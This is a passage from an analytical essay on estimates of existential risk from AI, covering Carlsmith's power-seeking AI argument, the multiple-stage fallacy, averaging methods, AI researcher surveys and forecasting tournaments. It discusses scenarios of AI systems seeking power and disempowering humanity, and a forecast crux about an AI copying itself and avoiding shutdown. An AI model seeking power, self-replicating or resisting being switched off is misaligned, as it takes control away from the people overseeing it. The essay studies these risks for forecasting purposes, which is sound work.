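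Giving each premise its own probability makes it easier to see what people disagree about. Thorstad thought affordable APS systems were more likely than Carlsmith did. His total was tiny mainly because of his figures for the third and fifth premises, which together made it 32,000 times lower than Carlsmith's figures for those premises would have. He wanted a stronger positive argument that AI systems would seek power at all, and he doubted that humans could lose power permanently.

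Another reviewer, Leopold Aschenbrenner, gave nearly the same total as Garfinkel, 0.5%, but for different reasons. Garfinkel thought it might be easy in practice to select systems that do not seek power. Aschenbrenner accepted Carlsmith's 40% for the third premise but gave the last one only 50%, because he thought AI systems that took over might have values close to human ones or better than them.

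Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, but he gave an overall estimate of 65%. One of his objections was that multiplying the probabilities of many steps tends to produce an answer that is too low.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky calls this problem the multiple-stage fallacy, and his main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages that Trump would have to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each, so his chance of surviving all six was 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article in an online encyclopedia, points out that by late March 2016 Trump had survived four of the stages. By Silver's figures, Trump then had a 25% chance of surviving the other two, but prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination,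 which he went on to win.

The early forecast may have been reasonable, since Trump's success surprised many people. The mistake was to think that a candidate who had survived four stages would still have only an even chance at the fifth. Suppose, using invented figures, that a forecaster is 50% confident that Trump's support is solid, which would give him a 90% chance at each stage, and 50% confident that it is fragile, which would give him a 10% chance. His chance of surviving any one stage, considered alone, is then 50%. But his chance of surviving all six is 27% (half of 0.9⁶ plus half of 0.1⁶), because solid support would help him at every stage. After four successes, the forecaster should be almost certain that the support is solid and give him an 81% chance of surviving the last two stages.

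Silver certainly knew that later probabilities should depend on earlier ones. Arbital suggests that even people who know this rule fail to imagine how much an early success would change their minds. They also avoid figures close to 0 or 100%, especially if they have read about overconfidence, so every extra stage lowers the answer. They may also miss routes that skip a stage. For example, Trump won so many delegates that the convention fight in Silver's last stage never took place. A sceptic who wants a low number can get one by listing more stages. Yudkowsky advises avoiding the method altogether.

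His other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them, will work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman replies that he was not a motivated sceptic. He wanted cryonics to work, and before building his model he had decided how high the probability must be for him to sign up. He also thinks that listing the steps protects people against the planning fallacy, which is expecting projects to go more smoothly than they do.

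Yudkowsky's advice seems too strong, because multiplying conditional probabilities is always correct when the inputs are correct. Some outcomes also require many things to happen. The blogger titotal observes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a forecaster who ignored the stages of a nomination race would have overrated earlier outsiders such as Herman Cain, whose campaign soon faded.

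### Soares against Carlsmith

Nate Soares gave the highest estimate among the reviewers, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligent AI. Carlsmith had included a three-premise version of his argument, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which also multiply to about 5%. Soares gave the same premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%.

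Most of his case is about AI and the people who build it. He thinks alignment only has to take longer than the time between the first sufficiently capable system and the first dangerous deployment for disaster to follow; it need not be extraordinarily hard. He expects that developers under pressure will deploy systems that show clear signs of trouble. He also thinks an AI system is unlikely to do a trillion dollars of damage without being able to kill everyone, so people may never get a warning of that size. If they did, he expects they would fail to act on it. The coronavirus pandemic was a $10 trillion warning, and he predicted that governments would still not end gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them.

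Carlsmith finds the example of virus research fairly compelling, but points out that much smaller disasters at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island turned many people against nuclear power. He also expects developers to spend years working with APS systems and learning from their failures before a single mistake could be fatal.

Carlsmith conceded part of the point about warnings. He had been thinking of changing the fifth premise, because most scenarios with a trillion dollars of damage may be ones in which humanity loses power altogether. Raising that premise's probability from 40% to 80% would by itself raise the product from 5.1% to 10.3%. That would be enough to account for the May 2022 revision, but he did not give it as the reason.

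Soares also criticises the method. Someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up with an estimate near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% falls between them, and Soares suspects that it mostly reflects the number of steps. He shows that the same habit can produce the opposite conclusion. Suppose humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy, and AI researchers take the problem seriously and competently. Moderate probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% then give a 22.5% chance of survival, so catastrophe looks likely.

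Carlsmith answered that some arguments do have many parts. For example, a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them deserves a very low probability. He thinks almost any story of an AI takeover includes most of his premises, whereas humanity might well survive even if some of Soares's three conditions failed. If humanity had a 30% chance of surviving when at least one condition failed (an invented figure), its overall chance of survival would be 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3, or 46%.

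Disagreements about AI change the result a lot, even when only two of Carlsmith's six inputs are replaced. With Soares's 90% for the third premise and 95% for the fifth, and Carlsmith's figures for the other four, the product is 27%. With Garfinkel's 15% and 30% for the same two premises, it is 1.4%. Soares also filled in all six premises and got 69%, only 8 percentage points below his three-step answer, so the six-step form doesn't force a low answer. Most of the gap between him and Carlsmith comes from their views about alignment and about how people will respond to accidents. The form may still have pulled Carlsmith's own inputs towards the middle. His three-step version is a weak check on that, because he was used to thinking in six steps and deliberately kept the two versions consistent.

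*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a health economist's entry for a 2022 essay prize, provides a better check. It surveyed 42 people from online communities that discuss AI risk. They directly estimated the chance that out-of-control AI would cause a catastrophe if anyone invented AGI, and also estimated each step in a version of Carlsmith's argument. The average direct answer was 23.2%, and multiplying the average answers for the steps gave 18.7%. Among the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%.

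Multiplying the steps lowered the answer by only about a fifth to a quarter. Some of that drop may come from multiplying group averages. If the same people are pessimistic about every step, the product of the group's averages will be lower than the average of the individual products. But the same people also answered both sets of questions and may have tried to make their answers agree, which would make the drop smaller.

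### When the inputs are uncertain

*'Dissolving' AI Risk* mainly argues that a single probability for each step hides much of the uncertainty. Its author used survey answers to give each step a range of possible values, then applied a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had developed for another problem. The method picks one value for each step, multiplies them, and repeats this many times with different values. The risk was below 3% in more than half of the results, below 1% in a third, and above 35% in about 8%.

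Low results are common because a single low value is enough to make the product low. Suppose each of two steps is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. If the steps are independent, the four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Three of these are below 10%, but the average of all four is 25%, the same as if each step had been 50%. Uncertainty about the inputs makes low results more common but does not lower the average. If the two steps always have the same value, the only possible products are 1% and 81%, and the average rises to 41%.

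Whether the survey answers imply a low risk therefore depends on how one averages the results. The essay's headline figure of 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, while the arithmetic mean of the same results is about 9.7%.

As a smaller example, the arithmetic mean of 1% and 50% is 25.5%. The geometric mean of odds uses the odds of each probability, p/(1−p), which are 1/99 and 1. The square root of their product is about 0.1005, which converts back to a probability of 0.1005/1.1005, or about 9.1%. This is the midpoint of the two probabilities on the log-odds scale.

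The right choice depends on what the two numbers describe. Suppose a coin toss decides between two urns, one with 1 black ball in 100 and the other with 50 in 100. The chance of drawing a black ball is 25.5%. Anyone who used 9.1% would be willing to sell a ticket that pays $100 on black for $10, and would lose $15.50 on average. The arithmetic mean is therefore correct when the numbers are the chances in two equally likely worlds.

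No such rule determines which mean to use when the numbers are two people's opinions about one event, but the geometric mean of odds has the advantage of giving the same result whether people average before or after updating on shared evidence. Suppose two people start at 1% and 50%, then learn something that is ten times as likely if the event is going to happen as if it isn't. Their probabilities rise to 9% and 91%, with an arithmetic mean of 50%. If they had averaged first, to 25.5%, and then updated, they would have reached 77%. The geometric mean of odds gives 50% in either order. Its disadvantage is that one extreme opinion can move it a long way.

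The estimates from Carlsmith's twelve reviewers show how large these differences can be. If "more than 77%" counts as 77% and "less than 0.001%" as 0.001%, the estimates' arithmetic mean is 17%, their median is 2.8%, and their geometric mean of odds is 1.3%. Leaving out Thorstad's estimate raises the geometric mean to 3.4% but the arithmetic mean only to 18%.

For someone deciding how much to spend on AI safety, an arithmetic mean weighted towards the reviewers they trust most seems the better choice if each reviewer might be right about the level of risk. The geometric mean makes more sense if the reviewers have all seen the same evidence and differ mainly through errors of judgement. The results in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* fit neither case well because many of them combine one person's answer to one step with another person's answer to the next. This can lose the connections between steps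 that conditional probabilities are meant to capture.

When a reader argued for the arithmetic mean, the author replied that the spread of results matters more than any average. If the risk is probably very low but might be very high, it is worth paying for research to find out which, such as research on how easy alignment will be. That seems right as long as the research can distinguish the two cases. A spread that only reflects people's differing temperaments would not justify the spending.

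### Why the estimates differ so widely

Multiplication explains part of the spread between forecasters. If six inputs are each too high or too low by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about five. titotal notes that such errors tend to spread estimates over many factors of ten. But twofold errors alone cannot produce the nearly four-million-fold range among Carlsmith's reviewers, which also required inputs as extreme as Thorstad's 0.1%.

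titotal gives more weight to the lack of useful data, even for risks with a long record. Researchers who studied more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years found a regular pattern in how the number of attacks falls as the death toll rises. Extending this pattern to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years, but titotal does not trust the figure. The data cover about three orders of magnitude in deaths, and the extension covers about seven more. If the line curved down very slightly, the answer could be 1,000 times lower. For AI there are too few deaths to draw a line at all, and they would tell us little about future systems.

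Small probabilities also lack natural limits. Someone guessing the population of Tanzania knows it is between ten thousand and a billion or so, but a forecaster could give extinction a chance of one in a thousand or one in a trillion. Modesty probabilities can therefore be far too high. In titotal's example, a man who knows little about volcanoes puts 5% on a giant eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years, when the best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Biases also affect these guesses, since films about killer robots may make a disaster seem more likely, while the habit of expecting life to go on as usual makes it seem less likely.

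The form of a question can matter even more. One group's median estimate of extinction risk fell by a factor of several hundred thousand after researchers asked for "1 in X" odds instead of a percentage and gave examples of rare events.

Some influences make estimates agree too much. A well-known thinker's guess of 5% can become the respectable answer in a community because people start from it or defer to it. Carlsmith's reviewers had seen his figures, and four of the twelve gave exactly his 80% for the second premise. They may have reached it independently, since 80% is a common round number, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than if they had not seen his answer. Carlsmith also said that the people he talks to most about AI are heavily selected for being worried about it.

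titotal concludes that these estimates are too uncertain to be informative and more likely to confuse people than to help them. That is a fair objection to treating 5% as a measurement, but some decisions need much less precision. If a precaution is worth its cost whenever the risk is above 0.1%, ten of the twelve reviewers gave estimates that would justify it.

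## Asking AI researchers: surveys and the effect of the question

Surveys are the main evidence of what AI researchers think about AI risk. Most of these researchers have not read a long argument on the subject, whereas Carlsmith's twelve reviewers had read one before they gave their estimates. The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which questioned researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. In the latest round, about half put the chance of human extinction or a comparable disaster at 10% or more. The value of that figure as evidence depends on whom AI Impacts asked, how it worded the question and who chose not to reply.

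### The wording of the extinction question

AI Impacts invites every author it can find from leading AI publications, rather than selecting experts by reputation. Since 2023, those publications have been five conferences and one journal. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the 2023 invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. Respondents volunteered and typically received $50. About 20,000 researchers got the invitation and 2,778 took part, a response rate of about 15%.

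Each respondent saw two questions that mentioned extinction. One asked for the chances of five long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The outcomes ranged from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The other asked how likely it was that "future AI advances" would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Some respondents, chosen at random, instead saw a version of this second question that named "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause, and others saw one that added a 100-year limit. The table gives the median answers.

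| Outcome | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" result of HLMI | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances | not asked | 5% | 5% |
| The same, from human inability to control AI | not asked | 10% | 10% |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | not asked | not asked | 5% |

Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so nobody can consistently think that extinction or disempowerment from this one cause is more likely than from AI advances in general. Yet the median answer to the question about losing control was twice as high in both years. Each respondent saw only one version, so no individual gave contradictory answers. But random assignment should produce groups with similar views, so the wording probably caused the difference. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier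 to imagine.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 round, reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes this bad, depending on the question. According to IFLScience, the other versions ranged from 41.2% to 51.4%, and the lowest share came from the question about "extremely bad" outcomes. That question required respondents to divide their probability among five outcomes, which may have left less for the worst one.

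In 2023, a minority of very high answers pulled the mean for the general question up to 16.2%, more than three times the median, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). About two thirds of that year's respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

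None of these figures is an estimate of extinction alone. AI Impacts acknowledges that some respondents commented on outcomes other than extinction, and that it does not know how they divided their probability between extinction and disempowerment.

### The answers from December 2024

AI Impacts published the results of its fourth survey round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports that the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. After the team removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 remained. The median answer to the general question was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%.

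The median doubled, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from one round number to the next when very few of them change their minds. Suppose 51 of 100 people say 5% and the other 49 say 10%, so the median is 5%. If two people move from 5% to 10%, the median becomes 10%, but the mean rises only from 7.45% to 7.55%. The lower response rate could also have changed who answered.

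The commentator Richard Hanania gives the quartiles of the 2024 answers as 1%, 10% and 25%, which would mean about a quarter of respondents said 1% or less and about a quarter said 25% or more. Portfolio's figures support the upper two numbers but provide no check on the 1%. When the team pooled the three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. If the 1% is right, the odds at the upper quartile are 33 times those at the lower one, and about half the respondents fall outside that range.

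Hanania takes the spread as a sign that the field cannot agree on anything, so outsiders have no consensus to trust. One reader replied that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance justify much the same policy, because both are far too high. This reply helps in deciding whether to take the problem seriously, but it helps less in deciding whether a measure such as a long halt to AI development is worth the benefits it would give up.

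The survey also shows how unsettled researchers' views are on when powerful AI will arrive. In 2016 the combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of existing by 2061. That date moved to 2047 in 2023 and to 2042 in 2024. But when AI Impacts asked in 2024 when it would be possible to automate every occupation, the date was 2098. Machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job, yet the two dates are 56 years apart. The survey team said it did not know why the gap was so large, though differences in definition and wording may contribute. If researchers' dates for two such similar events differ by half a century, they probably do not have precise beliefs about the consequences either.

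### Who replies

A survey with a 10% response rate misses the views of nine in ten of the people it invites. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who are unconcerned about AI risk often never opened the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and refused to take part because of them, arguing that the framing itself promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence.

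Only a strong bias of this kind would overturn the main result, though a moderate one would change it. In 2024, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance. If researchers with that view were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, the true share among those invited would be 34%, and if they were three times as likely, it would be 26%.

AI Impacts checked whether people already worried about AI were overrepresented in the 2023 data. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey, so few can have quit in protest at the later questions. Only 10.3% said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how many professional safety researchers can have taken part. The best evidence is that respondents who had thought about those effects only a little or very little also gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment.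 People already worried about AI therefore cannot be the reason the overall median was that high.

This evidence is better at ruling out an excess of worried respondents than at ruling out refusals by sceptics. A researcher who has barely considered the question may guess 5%, while one who finds it absurd may not respond at all. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain their decision, but only 12 people used it. Two of them objected to the consequences they expected from such research, including support for slowing AI down. AI Impacts thinks that such refusals are rare, but 12 people out of many thousands of non-respondents are too few to show this.

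Other differences in who takes part push the results in different directions. In 2023, women replied at about two thirds of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People with a first degree from Asia also replied less often, but gave higher estimates of the risk. According to Portfolio, the 2024 sample probably includes too few staff from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the places where AI Impacts looks for names. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that such surveys may attract too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

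A poll of people who chose to attend an event on AI risk is a poor guide to what AI researchers think. Before one such public event at Harvard, attendees answered a question adapted from the general AI Impacts one. Their median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, compared with 5% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists several possible reasons for the gap besides self-selection. The organisers added the word "unimpeded" to the question and offered ranges instead of a blank space, and more than two years of AI progress separated the two surveys.

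### Worries that researchers name for themselves

Few AI researchers name extinction as their main worry when the question doesn't mention it. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers. In answer to an open question about what worried them most, only 3% named a threat to human existence. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a Responsible AI UK article on the same survey, suggests that they are not. It lists malicious use at 11%, misuse at 10%, misinformation at 9% and jobs at 7%.

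The data don't fully support that answer. A person can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about fraud or propaganda, which they may see every day. The AI Impacts respondents of 2024 seem to have felt this way too. Portfolio reports that 83% of them thought the spread of false information through AI deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. AI Impacts, which has an interest in the comparison, points out that the London survey had a response rate of only 4%.

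If human extinction is rarely the first danger that comes to a researcher's mind, as the 3% suggests, many respondents probably had no probability ready before AI Impacts asked for one. Their answers may be quick guesses, which the wording of a question can easily shift.

In October 2026, the news site Cybernews ran a much smaller survey that used both probabilities and vaguer language. It questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers, including preprints. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI this century. Cybernews also asked how plausible it was that an AI system able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% found this very plausible, 33.3% somewhat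 plausible and 7.8% not at all plausible.

Nearly two thirds chose one of the two upper answers to the question about plausibility, which makes for the more striking headline. But "somewhat plausible" could mean 2% to one respondent and 40% to another, and a "major risk" need not end in a disaster. With only 103 respondents, even a random sample would leave a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points on a result of 40%. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of a group of surveyed researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. This is probably the same survey, since it matches the Cybernews results, in which nearly 40% favoured slowing down and 15.7% a temporary halt.

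### Percentages and "1 in X"

In an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, members of the public gave far lower estimates of extinction risk when asked for "1 in X" odds instead of percentages. They first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. AI Impacts reports that the resulting probabilities were lower by nearly six orders of magnitude. A drop of six full orders of magnitude, or a factor of a million, would turn an answer of 5% into 1 in 20 million.

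A request for a percentage makes people think of whole numbers from 0 to 100, where the smallest above zero is 1% and the familiar choices are 5%, 10% and 50%. The other format makes it easy to write a very small probability, but the lightning example suggests that a frightening event should have odds of one in hundreds of thousands. Either cue could influence the answer of someone without a settled belief. Because the experiment changed the format and added the examples at the same time, we can't tell from the comparison how much each contributed.

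AI Impacts doubts, for four reasons, that the effect undermines its own results. A researcher who believed the risk was one in a million and wanted to write a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, so it is hard to see why they would write 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it seems unlikely that all of them meant a tiny number. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave figures similar to or slightly higher than those of the rest, but one would expect lower figures if reflection led people to compare AI with rare events. Finally, AI Impacts knows of only one experiment that found the effect.

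These are good reasons to think that most researchers did not mean one in a million, but they do not show that the researchers had a stable belief near 5%. Rounding errors are a lesser concern, because if a quarter of respondents said 1% or less and all of them meant zero, correcting their answers would lower the mean by at most a quarter of a percentage point. The more serious possibility is that people who said 5% would have said 1 in 1,000 on another form and felt equally comfortable with that answer. AI Impacts could test this by giving the "1 in X" format, with and without the examples, to random groups of researchers in its next survey.

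### A lower bar for catastrophe

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, June 2026) reports figures that look much more alarming. In it, 272 experts judged 24 types of AI risk, from false information to weapons and cyberattacks. They gave 18 of the 24 more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if business continued as usual. If governments and companies took practical precautions, they still gave five risks more than a 10% chance, and all 24 more than 5%.

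Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere conducted the study in late 2025, using three rounds of the Delphi method with experts from 37 countries. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* explains that in this method, experts rate each risk anonymously, see how the others reasoned and then revise their ratings. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and the exchange of reasons can correct a simple misunderstanding. But after the first round the experts' estimates were no longer independent, so closer agreement at the end would be weak evidence that they were right.

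The probabilities are high largely because the definition of a catastrophe was broad. An outcome counted if it caused more than one million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. According to IDM, civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy also counted. Forecasting panels set their threshold for a global catastrophe at the death of 10% of humanity, which is more than 800 times as many deaths. The financial threshold is lower than the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and an AI-assisted attack on banks or power grids could pass it without killing anyone.

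An expert can therefore give a 10% chance to a catastrophe in the MIT sense and a very low chance to extinction. Suppose she thinks that one in 100 of these catastrophes would kill a tenth of humanity, and that one in ten of those would end in extinction (both figures are invented). She would then give a 0.1% chance to the larger disaster and a 0.01% chance to extinction. So the study does not conflict with far lower estimates for extinction, even those that cover a longer period.

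The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* presents the mean of the experts' probabilities, and a mean above 10% does not show that a typical expert gave more than 10%. If nine experts say 2% and a tenth says 90%, the mean is 10.8%.

If each of the 18 risks had exactly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. The real figure should be lower because the categories overlap and whatever makes one disaster likely may make others likely too. For example, a cyberattack that relied on a dangerous new AI capability might count under two categories.

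These estimates can be tested within a few years, unlike a forecast of extinction by 2100. If no such catastrophe happens by the end of 2030, that result will favour someone who gave a 10% chance of at least one over someone who gave 85%, by a ratio of 6 to 1 (0.90/0.15). The judges would still have to agree on how much of a $100 billion loss to blame on AI and what counts as civilisation-scale damage to democracy.

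## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and its follow-ups

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to work for four months on questions about human extinction and similar risks, and offered them money for persuading each other. A researcher filling in a survey may spend only a few minutes on such a question. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who pioneered the study of superforecasters, was one of the organisers. Superforecasters had mostly earned their records on questions that resolve within two years, and nobody knew whether their skill extended to forecasts about 2100.

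### How the tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. The 172 questions ranged from AI test scores in 2024 to human extinction by 2100.

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a four-stage process in which participants gave their own forecasts and reasons, then refined both in discussion with a team. Each team also summarised the main arguments its members had made on either side. The Institute gave prizes for good explanations and, according to its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), also tried out bonuses for people who both wrote persuasively and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts.

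The Institute can grade a forecast for 2024 or 2030 by waiting for the result. For later dates, it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed dividing people with strong forecasting records into two separate teams and paying each person according to how close their forecast came to the other team's median. The prize shrinks with the square of the distance, so if the other team's median is 3%, someone who says 5% gets a quarter as much as someone who says 4%.

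A forecaster who expects the other team to research a question carefully has reason to do the same research and report what it suggests. But forecasters can also win without doing the research. In the paper's example, three people win a prize only if they all give the same estimate of how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century. Each can write 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If all three write 0, they win, and none of them would gain by working harder. To rule this out, the paper assumes that at least one person will always do the serious work, that the others know this, and that everyone expects serious work to lead to the same answer. The last assumption is doubtful for AI, where people who have studied the subject for years give very different probabilities.

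Karger and colleagues also tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers they could check. They randomly assigned forecasters to either reciprocal scoring or ordinary scoring against the real outcome. The two groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than a control group that wasn't rewarded for accuracy. The experiment is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder, but it can't show that the method would expose an error that all the forecasters share. If everyone says 1% when the evidence supports 10%, a person who says 1% still gets the best possible score.

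The original reciprocal scoring design gives people with unusual opinions a reason to hide them. The tournament avoided this by asking participants for their own forecast and, separately, for predictions of what the experts and the superforecasters would forecast. Someone could therefore give an honest 20% chance of extinction and predict that the superforecasters would say 0.4%, without lowering their score. But a high reciprocal score then mainly shows that a person knows what the others think. Hadshar cites some evidence that people with high scores are also more accurate on short-range questions, though nobody has been able to check this over decades.

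### What the two groups predicted about AI

The table gives the median forecasts of the 88 superforecasters and roughly 30 AI experts who answered the questions on AI. Extinction here includes any fall in the world's population to below 5,000.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Global catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
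| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters', and their median for a global catastrophe is nearly six times as high. Dividing each group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure gives 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts. These are ratios of medians, so they only roughly describe what any one person believed, but they suggest that the groups disagreed much more about whether AI would kill a tenth of humanity than about whether such a disaster would then kill everyone.

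Teams that argued for low figures pointed out that people in remote places would be hard to kill and that humans would defend themselves. They also doubted that AI would advance quickly enough. Teams that argued for high figures listed many possible weapons, including engineered diseases, and said an AI system might need to succeed only once.

The superforecasters took the risk from AI seriously. They gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a global catastrophe by 2100, nearly twice the chance they gave AI, but they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. When the Institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. So groups whose probabilities differ tenfold can still have similar priorities.

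The participants who were best at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower risk estimates. Among the top fifth by reciprocal score, the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts. That would favour the low estimates if reciprocal scores measured long-range accuracy, but the expert figure comes from only five people. Hadshar adds that superforecasters had higher scores because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups were equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and have often discussed forecasts with each other, so some may have known what their friends would say.

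Selection also affected the experts. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement point out that about 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually worried. But the median in the much broader AI Impacts survey of the same year was 5%, which makes it less likely that the experts' 3% came only from selection. The comparison is loose because the survey's figure also covers disempowerment.

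### Four months of argument

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence, because participants had four months and a financial incentive to share their best arguments. They think it is easier to explain if people look for evidence that confirms their opinions, especially when no result will arrive soon enough to embarrass them. As evidence, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

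Some participants blamed the format. One waited more than a week for replies and had forgotten the subject by the time they arrived. Another wanted to arrange calls, because most of the discussion took place in written comments among about a dozen mostly anonymous users. These complaints are plausible, and they imply that closer contact should have produced more agreement.

After the tournament, the Institute also asked participants how likely extinction would be if AGI arrived by 2070. AGI here means AI that can cheaply replace human labour, or transform the world as much as that would. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 1%, compared with the 0.225% that the same people had given for extinction caused by AI. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. Hadshar takes this to suggest that the forecasts depend on when AGI arrives. However, the later question, as she quotes it,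 did not require AI to be the cause of extinction, and the superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes was already 1%. Some or all of the increase may therefore come from the change in the question.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023 the Institute ran a project that gave participants closer contact with each other. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about it. The concerned experts came through referrals from the effective altruism community and from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Over eight weeks the participants read, wrote and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

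In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said their changes had not come from the project's arguments. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main obstacle to agreement. However, one reader noticed that the sceptics' summary left out a central claim of the concerned group, that survival requires many things to go right.

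Participants also looked for cruxes, which in this project meant questions that would mostly be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their views about 2100. Answering one of the best was expected to close only 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between the median pair, or about 5% of the gap. That question concerned events within seven years, but most of the disagreement was about what would happen later.

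A question can have a small expected effect on a forecast even if one of its answers would change the forecast a lot. One strong crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger says the sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, and that it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. For those figures to be consistent, a negative answer must lower the estimate to about 0.09%, because 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.09% is about 0.1%. The sceptics therefore saw a 99% chance that the answer would barely change their estimate. The concerned group thought a positive answer more likely, so a negative one would reassure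 them more.

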